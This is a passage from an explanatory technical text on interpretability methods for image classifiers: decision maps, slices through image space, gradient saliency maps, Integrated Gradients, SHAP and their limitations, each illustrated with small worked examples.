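The count for the grid points was exactly 2 almost everywhere in the original and supervised maps. It averaged 2.20 for DeepView, but fell to nearly 2 when Wang and Telea sampled DeepView's most complicated areas more finely. DeepView also produces a sheet, but a more crumpled one, because the method is designed to make it pass through the individual data points. Increasing the resolution adds more points on the same sheet and shows nothing on either side of it.

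Two maps of one classifier can disagree without either being wrong, since they cut the boundary in different places. The original and supervised methods produce smoother surfaces that run further from the training images, so their maps show how the classifier extrapolates. DeepView's surface stays close to the training images and shows how the classifier behaves between them. *Investigating desirable properties of inverse projections and decision maps* found more generally that smoother surfaces approximate the data points less well. A tidy map is therefore likely to consist of images that resemble the real ones less.

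Recent methods change where the sheet lies or how it is computed. *MultiInv* (Blumberg, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes the inverse projection by multilateration, which locates an unknown point from its distances to known ones. *LCIP* (Wang, Telea and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the sheet through the data space, though each position still gives a surface. *ShapDBM* (2026) builds decision maps in the space of Shapley values, the contributions that SHAP assigns to the features. Two images are close together in this space when the features contribute to their predictions in similar ways, even if their pixels differ.

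### Distances that the colours hide

On a decision map, a point deep inside a region looks unlikely to change label. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024), in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, tested that impression on a neural network for handwritten digits by overlaying further measurements on the usual map. Most of these measurements use gradients of the classifier, the inverse projection or both, so the method works only if those parts are differentiable.

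One overlay shows the distance from each artificial image to the true boundary in the image space, as estimated by DeepFool, which may overstate it. The network's confidence was close to 100% nearly everywhere except along the edges of the regions. The distances varied widely within a region, and some entire regions lay close to the true boundary, including points far from any change of colour in the plot. As in the two-pixel example, the network could be highly confident about an image close to the boundary.

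Another overlay shows the distance to the nearest training image. It reveals areas where the network is confident about images unlike any it was trained on. In the area for the digit 1, the artificial images stayed close to real ones even beyond the last training point, probably because 1s vary little. At the border between 2 and 6, the artificial images were far from any training image of the predicted class.

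A further overlay shows how much the inverse projection stretches the plane. At each point it computes

√(‖∂g/∂u‖² + ‖∂g/∂v‖²),

which combines how fast all the pixel values change as one moves right and as one moves up. In the three-pixel example this is √2 everywhere. Where it is large, neighbouring points on the map stand for very different images, and the exact position of a boundary means little. Machado and colleagues found one such area deep inside a region, where it did no harm, and two near boundaries, where it did. This overlay also helps with suspicious islands, since an island in a strongly stretched area is more likely to come from the inverse projection.

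The researchers tested the overlays by retraining the network. They measured how steeply each class score changes with the input, then added wrongly labelled artificial digits to the 5,000 training examples. Adding ten in a steep area visibly changed the map, while adding a hundred in a shallow area hardly changed it. In a second experiment, on small colour photographs, they placed wrongly labelled examples close to the boundary. When these amounted to 5% of the original training set, accuracy on new photographs fell by 2.2%. That many wrong labels would reduce accuracy somewhat wherever they were placed, so the comparison between steep and shallow areas is better evidence that the overlays measure something real.

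The photograph experiment also used a common shortcut. A pretrained network first turned each photograph into 4,096 features, and the map showed a smaller classifier that worked on those features. Each point on such a map represents a list of features, not a viewable picture. Distances on the map measure differences in features, so a short distance may correspond to a large or small change in the pixels.

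### Slices through real images

A slice avoids projections altogether. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, take three real images and colour the flat plane that passes through them. If the images are p, q and r, every point of the plane has the form

x = p + a(q − p) + b(r − p).

The image x is p when a = b = 0, q when a = 1 and b = 0, and r when a = 0 and b = 1. Inside the triangle between these points, x is a blend of the three photographs. With a = b = 1/3, each contributes a third. Outside the triangle, at least one photograph has a negative weight, so some pixels can become darker than black or brighter than white.

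This construction involves no learning, so it cannot produce false islands like those in the sandal example. When the axes are perpendicular and use equal units, distances on the plot match distances in the image space. But most of the plotted points are blends of two or three images, which the classifier never saw in training.

It might seem fairer to cut through the image space at random. Somepalli and colleagues explain with a lemma why this would give an empty picture. Take a network with an output between 0 and 1, such as the probability of "cat", and suppose that this output changes by at most L when the image moves by one unit of distance. Now draw every pixel at random between 0 and 1. Standard results on such functions imply that the chance of the output differing from its median by more than t is at most

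L e^(−πt²/L²) / (πt).

This bound does not depend on the number of pixels. With L = 0.1 and t = 0.2, the chance is below one in a million. An output that can change by 0.1 per unit could go from 0 to 1 over 10 units, and two random colour images of 32 by 32 pixels are typically about 23 units apart. But the network gives almost the same output for nearly all random images, so a slice through three of them would normally have a single colour.

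The bound is useful only for a sufficiently smooth network. With L = 1 and the same t, it exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. Still, it explains why a random sample of the image space is uninformative, because nearly all of that space is noise and photographs occupy a tiny part of it.

Moving from a photograph in random directions doesn't help much either. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including the shortest way to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a path in a random direction typically has to be about 55 times as long as the shortest path to reach it. However, a plane through three photographs of different classes is certain to cross a boundary if the classifier labels them differently.

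The same plane can be used for any network, so slices allow a direct comparison of boundaries. Somepalli and colleagues define a reproducibility score as the share of points that two networks label the same way, averaged over many triples of photographs. Training the same architecture twice from different random starting weights produced very similar slices, and wide networks, which have more units per layer, were the most consistent. Changing the architecture visibly changed the boundaries. Two accurate networks agree on the three photographs and usually on points near them, so accuracy guarantees part of the agreement. Differences between scores are therefore more informative than their absolute values.

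The same researchers varied the width of a network and found the least reproducible boundaries at an intermediate size, near the point where the network can just fit all its training data. The slices at that width broke up into many small regions, which were different after a second training run. Much narrower and much wider networks had few regions and reproducible boundaries. This is plausibly because a network with barely enough capacity has to bend its boundary sharply around awkward examples, in a way that depends on its random starting weights. Wider networks can fit the same examples with smoother boundaries.

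Separate fragments on a slice can belong to the same decision region, just as a cut across both arms of a horseshoe shows two pieces. The paths that Fawzi and colleagues found between images with the same label suggest that this happens often, because those paths could bend through all the dimensions of the image space, while a path on a slice can use only two. The number of fragments therefore measures how intricate the boundary is along the plane, not how many regions the classifier has.

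### Exact boundaries on a slice

A slice made from a grid can also miss fragments narrower than the grid spacing. SplineCam, which Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues presented in 2023, removes this problem for piecewise linear networks. Many image networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two modes, the network acts as a linear classifier.

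A network with two such units and two pixels shows how this leads to an exact boundary. Let the difference between the scores of A and B be

d = max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + max(0, x₂ − 0.5) − 0.2.

The units switch at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5, and these two lines divide the square of possible images into four pieces. Where both pixels are below 0.5, d is always −0.2, so there is no boundary. Where only the first pixel is above 0.5, the boundary is the line x₁ = 0.7, and where only the second pixel is, the boundary is x₂ = 0.7. Where both pixels are above 0.5, the boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 1.2. The full boundary runs vertically up to (0.7, 0.5), diagonally to (0.5, 0.7), and then horizontally to the left edge.

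SplineCam does this layer by layer on a chosen slice. It cuts the slice along the lines where the first layer's units switch, then cuts each piece along the next layer's switching lines, and so on. In each final piece, it solves for the boundary as for a linear classifier. It can't miss a narrow region because it doesn't rely on a grid.

The method has to check every piece from one layer against the units of the next, so the amount of computation depends on the number of pieces, which grows with the number of units and the size of the slice. For large networks, the method is therefore practical only on small areas. It also requires piecewise-linear arithmetic, which rules out a standard vision transformer because it uses softmax inside its layers. The result is exact only for the slice, so the choice of plane matters as much as before.

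The choice of slice can change how curved a boundary looks. In *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks* (2018), Fawzi and colleagues found that the boundary near real images was flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. A slice along two arbitrary directions would probably show an almost straight line, while one along a curved direction would show a bend at the same place. A straight line on a slice is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is simple.

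The boundary also looks different depending on which layer's features are used as coordinates. The last step of most networks is a weighted sum of the previous layer's features, so the boundary between any two classes is exactly flat in the space of those features, as in a linear support vector machine. The earlier layers are nonlinear, so the boundary can be folded in pixel space even if a plot of the last features shows straight borders. Such a plot also doesn't indicate how many pixels would have to change to change the label.

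### Choosing a picture

A decision map with the overlays of Machado and colleagues is needed to see which classes border each other, or which parts of a whole dataset have few training images to support them. A set of slices is better for checking whether two trained networks draw the same boundary, because it shows their decisions without a projection. SplineCam is worth the computation when the exact boundary in a small area matters, for instance when checking whether a narrow region exists.

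None of these plots can show which part of an image led to its label. On a decision map, one of the horse photographs with a copyright tag mentioned earlier is a dot among other horses. On a slice, it is a corner of a triangle in the colour for "horse". The dot and the corner would look the same whether the classifier relied on the horse or only on the tag. Finding out which it used requires examining the pixels of the photograph itself.

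## Gradient maps

The gradient map is the neural network counterpart of the weight picture. It shows the slope of the score with respect to each pixel at one image. Many later saliency maps are modified gradient maps, so they often have the same weaknesses.

### From slopes to a picture

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. To explain its label for one image x₀, they treat the network as linear in the immediate surroundings of that image:

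S(x) ≈ w·x + b,

where S is the score of one class and w is the gradient of S at x₀. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes slopes during training, finds every entry of w in a single pass from the score back to the pixels.

A colour pixel has three slopes, for red, green and blue, but the map shows only one number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest of the three. If the slopes are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the map shows 0.7. The viewer can't tell that this number belongs to green, or that more green would lower the score.

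Whether to drop the signs of the slopes depends on the images. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) got clearer maps for photographs by dropping them. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one give slopes of opposite sign. Handwritten digits are always white on black, so for them a positive slope does indicate evidence for the class. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the slopes at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have far larger slopes than the rest and can otherwise leave the map almost entirely black.

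Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large slopes to lie on the object. For a localisation contest, they took the 5% of pixels with the largest slopes and used colour to extend them to the whole object. With five guesses per image, this method failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked object locations. The result is respectable for a network trained only on labels, but the colour step contributed to it, and good localisation does not establish that the maps are faithful to the network.

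"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" differentiates the class score instead of the softmax probability. In a related experiment, the paper generates an image to represent each class, and it uses the score there too because the probability can rise when the scores of other classes fall. Using the score keeps the picture to one class.

### Noise and SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps of photographs look like scattered dots, only roughly concentrated on the object. The dots could be accurate if the network depends on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues propose another explanation, that the gradients fluctuate sharply between images that look identical.

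The two-unit ReLU network from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its score difference was

d = max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + max(0, x₂ − 0.5) − 0.2.

At (0.49, 0.8) the slopes of d are (0, 1), and at (0.51, 0.8) they are (1, 1). Pixel 1 goes from irrelevant to as important as pixel 2, although the image has barely changed and d has risen only from 0.10 to 0.11. A deep network has a great many such switching points. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the slopes of one pixel in a photograph while adding noise too faint for a person to see. The slopes changed considerably, although the network classified every image correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, calls this problem gradient shattering and notes that it grows with network depth.

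SmoothGrad averages the fluctuations out. It adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map M, repeats this n times and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + εᵢ),

where each εᵢ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10–20% of the brightness range usually worked well, and that more than 50 samples changed little. In the two-unit network with σ = 0.1, the smoothed slope of pixel 1 is 0.46 at brightness 0.49 and 0.54 at 0.51, instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

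Averaging the slopes over noisy copies gives the same result as averaging the scores first and then taking the slope. With enough samples, SmoothGrad is therefore the gradient map of a blurred version of the classifier. It is hard to establish whether this map describes the original classifier better than the raw slopes do. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent, but they acknowledge that they had no ground truth to measure against, so their evidence supports the maps' plausibility more than their faithfulness to the classifier.

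The noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. For a black pixel, half of the samples fall below the value for black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range values add further noise, in a proportion of up to 12.62%, and proposes adapting the sampling.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each slope by the pixel's value turns a map of sensitivity into an estimate of contribution. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the pixel were set to zero. For a linear score, the estimate is exact and gives the contributions (1.6, −0.3) found earlier for the two-pixel image against a black baseline. Some more elaborate methods reduce to the same product. According to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ancona and colleagues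 proved this for versions of layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT in ReLU networks with a zero baseline and no added constants.

The product of the gradient and the image usually looks sharper than the gradient alone, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image. An edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. A pixel with the value 0 also always gets an attribution of 0. If 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

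How the program encodes brightness determines which pixels gradient times input hides. Simonyan and colleagues centred their training images on zero, so in their network this method would hide pixels of average colour instead of black ones.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes one rule in the backward pass. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU unit passes a slope down towards the pixels if the image switched the unit on, and blocks it otherwise. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) adds the condition that the slope arriving from above must be positive. This condition comes from an earlier method, the deconvolutional network (deconvnet), which applies only that condition. The table shows what each method passes down.

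| Input to the unit | Slope from above | Ordinary gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (on) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 (on) | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 (off) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 (off) | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces crisp maps, often with clean outlines of the object. But the maps no longer show the score's actual gradient, and Springenberg and colleagues themselves call them an "imputed version" of it. Suppose a score is max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂). At (0.8, 0.3) the gradient is (1, −1), while guided backpropagation returns (1, 0). Increasing pixel 2 lowers the score, but the map assigns that pixel zero. Wang and colleagues consider this loss of negative influence a clear drawback.

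The crisp outlines are themselves a reason for suspicion. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) concludes from a mathematical analysis that guided backpropagation partially reconstructs the input image, in a way unrelated to the network's decision. This fits an observation by Smilkov and colleagues on photographs that contained objects of two classes. Guided backpropagation separated the maps of the two classes least well of the methods they compared. (A later section covers a more direct test, which replaces the trained weights with random ones.)

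### Saturation

A slope describes small changes, and a pixel can be responsible for a score that small changes no longer affect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates this with a network that has one input and one ReLU unit:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The score f(x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the score is 1, and all of it comes from the input, since f(0) = 0. But the slope there is 0, so the gradient map is blank.

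Gradient times input gives 2 × 0 = 0, and guided backpropagation also gives 0 because the unit is off. SmoothGrad finds a nonzero slope only in samples below 1. With σ = 0.5, about 2% of samples fall there, so it returns roughly 0.02. These values correctly describe the function near x = 2, but they don't measure how much the input contributed to the output.

Large image networks saturate as well. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) dimmed 30 random photographs towards black and compared the activity inside an Inception network on the dimmed and original versions. In the deepest layer examined, with 50,176 units, the pattern of activity hardly changed until brightness fell below about 60% of the original. Slopes at the original image therefore reveal little about what the network gained from the photograph's brightness. They aren't necessarily all zero, because dimming changes all pixels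 together and a change to a few of them may still matter. Integrated Gradients, the subject of the next section, is a response to this problem.

### Adding the same function to every score

A map of a single class score has a problem that would remain even if the slopes were perfectly smooth and never saturated. Take two classes with the scores

(x₁, 0).

The first class wins whenever x₁ is positive, and pixel 2 plays no role. Now add 5x₂ to both scores:

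(x₁ + 5x₂, 5x₂).

The difference between the scores is still x₁, so every label, every softmax probability and the decision boundary stay the same. But the gradient of the first score has changed from (1, 0) to (1, 5), so pixel 2 now looks five times as important as pixel 1. At the image (0.8, 0.3), gradient times input changes from (0.8, 0) to (0.8, 1.5). SmoothGrad doesn't correct this, because the added slope is 5 everywhere and averaging preserves it.

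In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make this argument for any number of classes and any added function g. One could choose g so that its slopes form a drawing of a cat, and if g were large enough, the gradient map of every image would show that cat. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it is the same with or without g.

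It is puzzling that real gradient maps resemble objects at all if the slopes of a score can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also act as a rough model of the images themselves. If so, a high score for "cat" also means that the image is a likely picture of a cat, and the slopes show how to change the image to make it a more typical one. Adding g changes this hidden model of images without changing how the network classifies them.

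The researchers tested the idea on small photographs in 100 classes. They gave one network extra training to make its hidden model match the real images, which lowered its accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%, and trained another to make the match worse. They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest slopes with the image's mean colour and measured how well each network classified the result. The better-matched network did better than an ordinary one, and the mismatched network did worst. More surprisingly, the better-matched network's slopes also identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels more accurately than the ordinary network's own slopes did. So a map can do well in a removal test without coming from the classifier under test, presumably because it reflects what objects in photographs generally look like.

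The argument proves that a classifier's decisions do not determine its single-score map. It doesn't prove that ordinary training adds a large common function to the scores, and the experiment doesn't measure such a function. Srinivas and Fleuret nonetheless advise against using the gradients of single scores to explain decisions, and a map that cancels any common function takes hardly more computation.

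### Contrasting classes

The simplest gradient map uses the gradient of the difference between two class scores. In the example, this gradient is (1, 0) both before and after the shift. As with the first two-pixel classifier, the map shows which small changes would favour one class over the other.

The difference requires a choice of rival class. The logarithm of the softmax probability p_c brings in all the rivals at once, with the gradient

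∇ log p_c = ∇S_c − Σ pⱼ ∇Sⱼ.

The sum is the average gradient of all the class scores, weighted by their probabilities. Adding the same function to every score changes both terms equally, so the function cancels. This happens because the probability depends on the other classes, which is why Simonyan and colleagues had avoided using the probability.

The weakness of this version is that its slopes shrink as the network becomes more certain. With two classes, it equals the gradient of the score difference multiplied by the probability of the less likely class. At (0.8, 0.3) that probability is 0.31, and the map is (0.31, 0). When the network is almost certain, the probability is close to zero, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can then easily dominate the slopes. The gradient of the score difference alone does not have this problem.

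Neither kind of contrast fixes saturation or noisy slopes. Srinivas and Fleuret use a tiny, rapid ripple to show that nearly identical models can have very different slopes. Adding 0.001 sin(10,000x₂) to a score difference changes it by at most 0.001, which would almost never alter a label, but can change its slope with respect to pixel 2 by as much as 10.

### Whether large slopes mark the evidence

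*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested the assumption behind all these maps, that pixels with larger slopes matter more to the prediction. The researchers computed a gradient map for every image in a dataset and made two copies of the dataset. In one copy they kept only the pixels with the largest slopes, up to a certain percentage, and in the other they kept the same percentage with the smallest slopes. They set all other pixels to zero. They then trained a new network on each copy and subtracted the accuracy of the smallest-slope network from that of the largest-slope network. A positive difference means that the pixels with larger slopes were more informative, and a random ranking would give a difference of zero on average.

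The results for standard networks were poor. The slopes of a simple network did no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing, although they passed the test on photographs of house numbers. On two sets of object photographs, the pixels with the smallest slopes were more useful than those with the largest whenever the copies kept less than about 40% of the pixels.

Results improved with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to cause errors, so that the network learns to resist them. The slopes of these networks gave positive results on all four datasets. For three further architectures, with 20% of the pixels kept, standard training gave about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while adversarial training gave roughly 15.

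The new networks may have learned to use different pixels from the original one, so this test cannot show which ones the original relied on. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew the answer. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern block changed almost none of their predictions.

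The gradient maps of the standard networks nonetheless highlighted both blocks. Those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call their explanation feature leakage, meaning that the map of one image also marks places where the evidence lies in other images. As a control, they trained standard networks on a version of the data with the digit always at the top, and the slopes in the pattern block largely disappeared. These networks had learned to detect digits only at the top. When the researchers moved the digit to the bottom, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing.

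The score x₁ + x₂ gives a simple example of the effect. Suppose each image has the value 1 or −1 in one position, which gives the class, and 0 in the other. The gradient is (1, 1) for every image, because a signal in the empty position would count just as much. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer, trained on images with many positions. They show that this data has a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient is equally large at every position where the signal can occur and zero elsewhere. In a small experiment, a network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

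The slopes in the pattern block therefore accurately measure sensitivity, since strokes of a digit drawn there could change the score. A reader would be mistaken, however, to take the highlighted pattern as the reason for the label. In the miniature example, gradient times input would avoid this mistake by returning (1, 0) for an image with a 1 in the first position. That works only because the other position is empty, whereas the pattern block of BlockMNIST contains lines.

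Shah and colleagues found the same leakage, with both blocks highlighted, when they used SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers small patches of the image and records the change in score. Contrasting the classes does not solve the problem either. They repeated their test on the object photographs with the gradient of the training loss, which is the log-probability gradient with its sign reversed, and standard networks still failed when the copies kept less than 30% of the pixels.

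Adversarial training suppressed the leakage in all of these methods, though Shah and colleagues do not establish how. It is of limited use for explaining a classifier already in service because it produces a different network, whose cleaner map may be wrong about the original. In the study's experiments, the new network was also less accurate on unaltered images.

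## Integrated Gradients, SHAP and scores that add up to the prediction

A gradient map measures slopes only at the image itself, so it is blank wherever the score has flattened out. Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, adds up the slopes along a path from a baseline to the image. SHAP instead compares scores with different regions of the image present or missing. Both aim for completeness, which means their attributions should sum to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Completeness doesn't imply that brightening a pixel with a positive attribution would raise the score, though people often draw conclusions like this from the attributions.

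### Integrated Gradients

Call the baseline x′ and the image x. The points on the straight line between them are x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. If the baseline is black, this line is a series of pictures in which the photograph gradually brightens. The method computes the gradient at every point, averages each pixel's slopes, and multiplies the average by the distance the pixel has moved:

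IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The saturated function from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), shows the benefit. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1.

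A complete map needs a baseline. If a score is 1 for every possible image, no pixel affects it, so every attribution should be 0, but without a baseline the attributions would have to sum to 1. A baseline fixes this because the attributions then sum to the image's score minus the baseline's score, which is 1 − 1 = 0.

Programs replace the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. In the example, five equal steps, with the slope taken at the end of each, give 0.8, and 25 steps give 0.96. The shortfall is detectable because completeness requires a total of 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, and recommends adding steps if the error is larger.

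Other paths also give complete maps, but they can divide the credit differently. Take the score x₁x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the image (1, 1). If pixel 1 brightens first, the score stays at 0 until pixel 2 brightens, so pixel 2 gets all the credit. The opposite order gives all the credit to pixel 1. On the straight path, both pixels brighten together and each gets 0.5. The same paper proves that the straight path is the only single path that always gives equal credit to pixels with interchangeable roles and equal values. Mathematicians have since derived Integrated Gradients from several other sets of conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* accepts this as support for the method but notes that each proof fixes the kind of attribution and the path in advance.

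*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that the integral can also fail to exist for networks that use ReLU units or take a maximum. Let the score be max(a, b), where a and b are the strengths of two regions, with a = b = 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. The two are equal along the entire path, and the maximum has no defined slope where they are equal. A program will still return a result, but the result depends on how it computes the maximum. If it takes the slope of a ReLU at 0 to be 0, as is common, then computing the maximum as b + max(0, a − b) gives b the whole score, while computing it as a + max(0, b − a) gives a the whole score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for similar reasons, the original proof of completeness does not cover every network. An exact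 tie along a whole path is probably rare in photographs.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values split the credit equally in the tied maximum. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For an image, the method adds regions one at a time, credits each with the change in score when it is added, and averages these credits over all possible orders. If a is added first, it raises max(a, b) from 0 to 1, and b then adds nothing. The reverse happens if b is added first, so each region receives 0.5. Covering one region at a time would give both of them 0, because the other region keeps the score at 1.

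For M regions the average is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where S runs over all sets of regions without region i, |S| is the number of regions in S, and f(S) is the score when only those regions are present. With two regions, both weights are 1/2.

SHAP uses Shapley values to explain a classifier's predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017) show in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that, among methods that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The numbers must sum to the prediction, a missing feature must get 0, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

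Shapley values take a lot of computation. Twenty regions have about a million combinations, and if every pixel of a 100 by 100 image counts as a region, a single order of arrival takes 10,000 runs of the network. For photographs, people therefore usually group similar neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels, and the map shows one value per patch. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP scores only a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted linear model to the results, with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values. LIME fits a similar model with different weights. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for images of handwritten digits.

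Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are well defined. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and earned $1 for each correct answer by the top scorer. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives the first man all $5, because he has the highest score at every point on the path. People's divisions agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, but Integrated Gradients was not in the comparison. This is evidence about how people like to share credit, and so about plausibility. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* discusses a similar disagreement over the minimum of two inputs and calls the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

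### What the map compares the image with

SHAP also needs a stand-in for missing information, because a classifier cannot run on half an image. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, f(S) is the average prediction over all images that share the regions in S. Nobody can compute this average exactly for photographs, so programs fill the missing regions with pixels from other training images, with an average, or with a blur. If the score is linear, filling with training pixels gives each pixel an attribution equal to its slope times its difference from the average. Integrated Gradients gives the same result when its baseline is the average.

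Black and white baselines gave different maps for the two-pixel image (0.8, 0.3), with d = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. The table adds two more baselines: the average training image, which is mid-grey here, and a blurred copy of the image, with both pixels set to their mean.

| Baseline | d at the baseline | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | −0.5 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| White (1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
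| Average (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blurred (0.55, 0.55) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Pixel 2 is evidence against class A in the row with the black baseline and evidence for it in the other three rows. The average image happens to lie on the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, so with that baseline the attributions sum to the explained image's whole margin of 0.8.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits each Integrated Gradients score into the product of two factors, the pixel's distance from the baseline and the average slope along the path. Like gradient times input, the method therefore gives 0 to any pixel that has the baseline's colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this in a photograph of a killer whale, where a black baseline leaves the black parts of the animal unmarked. A baseline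 of any other single colour misses pixels of that colour in the same way.

A blurred baseline is biased towards edges and fine texture, which receive most of the attribution because blurring barely changes pixels in smooth areas. A baseline of random noise doesn't consistently miss any one colour, but some noise pixels will match the image by chance, so the method must average attributions over many noise images. Expected gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients, averages over baselines drawn from the training images, but it needs more samples before the attributions settle.

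*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared these baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by replacing the top-ranked pixels and measuring how far the score fell. Training images and uniform noise did well. The blurred baseline did equally well when the replacement was also a blur, which suggests that a baseline's result depends partly on how well it matches the replacement. The article does not identify a best baseline.

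More recent measurements differ on how much the choice of baseline matters. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested ordinary Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs. Its score on DiffID, a faithfulness measure where higher is better, was 0.16 with an all-zero baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blur. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve baselines with its own variant of the method. In a deletion test, which removes the top-ranked pixels first, the scores for black, white, a random colour and the average colour were all between 0.536 and 0.538 on one network. The results are compatible because the methods differ and the second comparison includes only single-colour baselines. An average over many photographs can also stay the same while individual maps vary as much as the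 rows of the table.

### Why completeness does not settle local questions

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting whether slightly brightening a pixel would raise the score.

One pixel is enough to see why. Let t be its brightness, on a scale that continues past 1, and compare two models:

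f(t) = t

h(t) = 4t up to t = 0.5, and 3 − 2t from there on.

The score of the second model, h, rises to 2 at t = 0.5 and falls back to 1 at t = 1. Both models score 0 at the baseline (t = 0) and 1 at the image (t = 1). Since there is only one pixel, completeness requires its attribution to be 1 in both models. But the slope at the image is +1 for f and −2 for h, so brightening the pixel raises f's score and lowers h's.

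Anyone who tries to infer the direction from the attribution sees the number 1 for both models, so whatever rule they use, they answer "falling" with the same probability p for each. They are right about f with probability 1 − p and about h with probability p. These probabilities sum to 1, so their average accuracy across the two models is 1/2, the same as if they ignored the map and tossed a coin.

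Bilodeau and colleagues state this in the language of statistical tests. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the initial hypothesis, here that the score rises, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the alternative. Both refer to the least favourable model in the class. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for every test that uses only the attributions. It applies to any pair of behaviours within a chosen range around the pixel's present value, so it also covers the question of whether the model responds to a watermark pixel at all.

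Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels. Under the paper's definition, if a score is a sum of functions of single pixels, each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function, so each pixel can be treated alone. The proof fixes the model's behaviour inside the chosen range and changes the score outside it to give the attribution any desired value. In h, the steep climb before 0.5 compensates for the fall after it. Conversely, a model that starts from −4 at the baseline but equals t near the image, and so behaves exactly like f there, has an attribution of 5.

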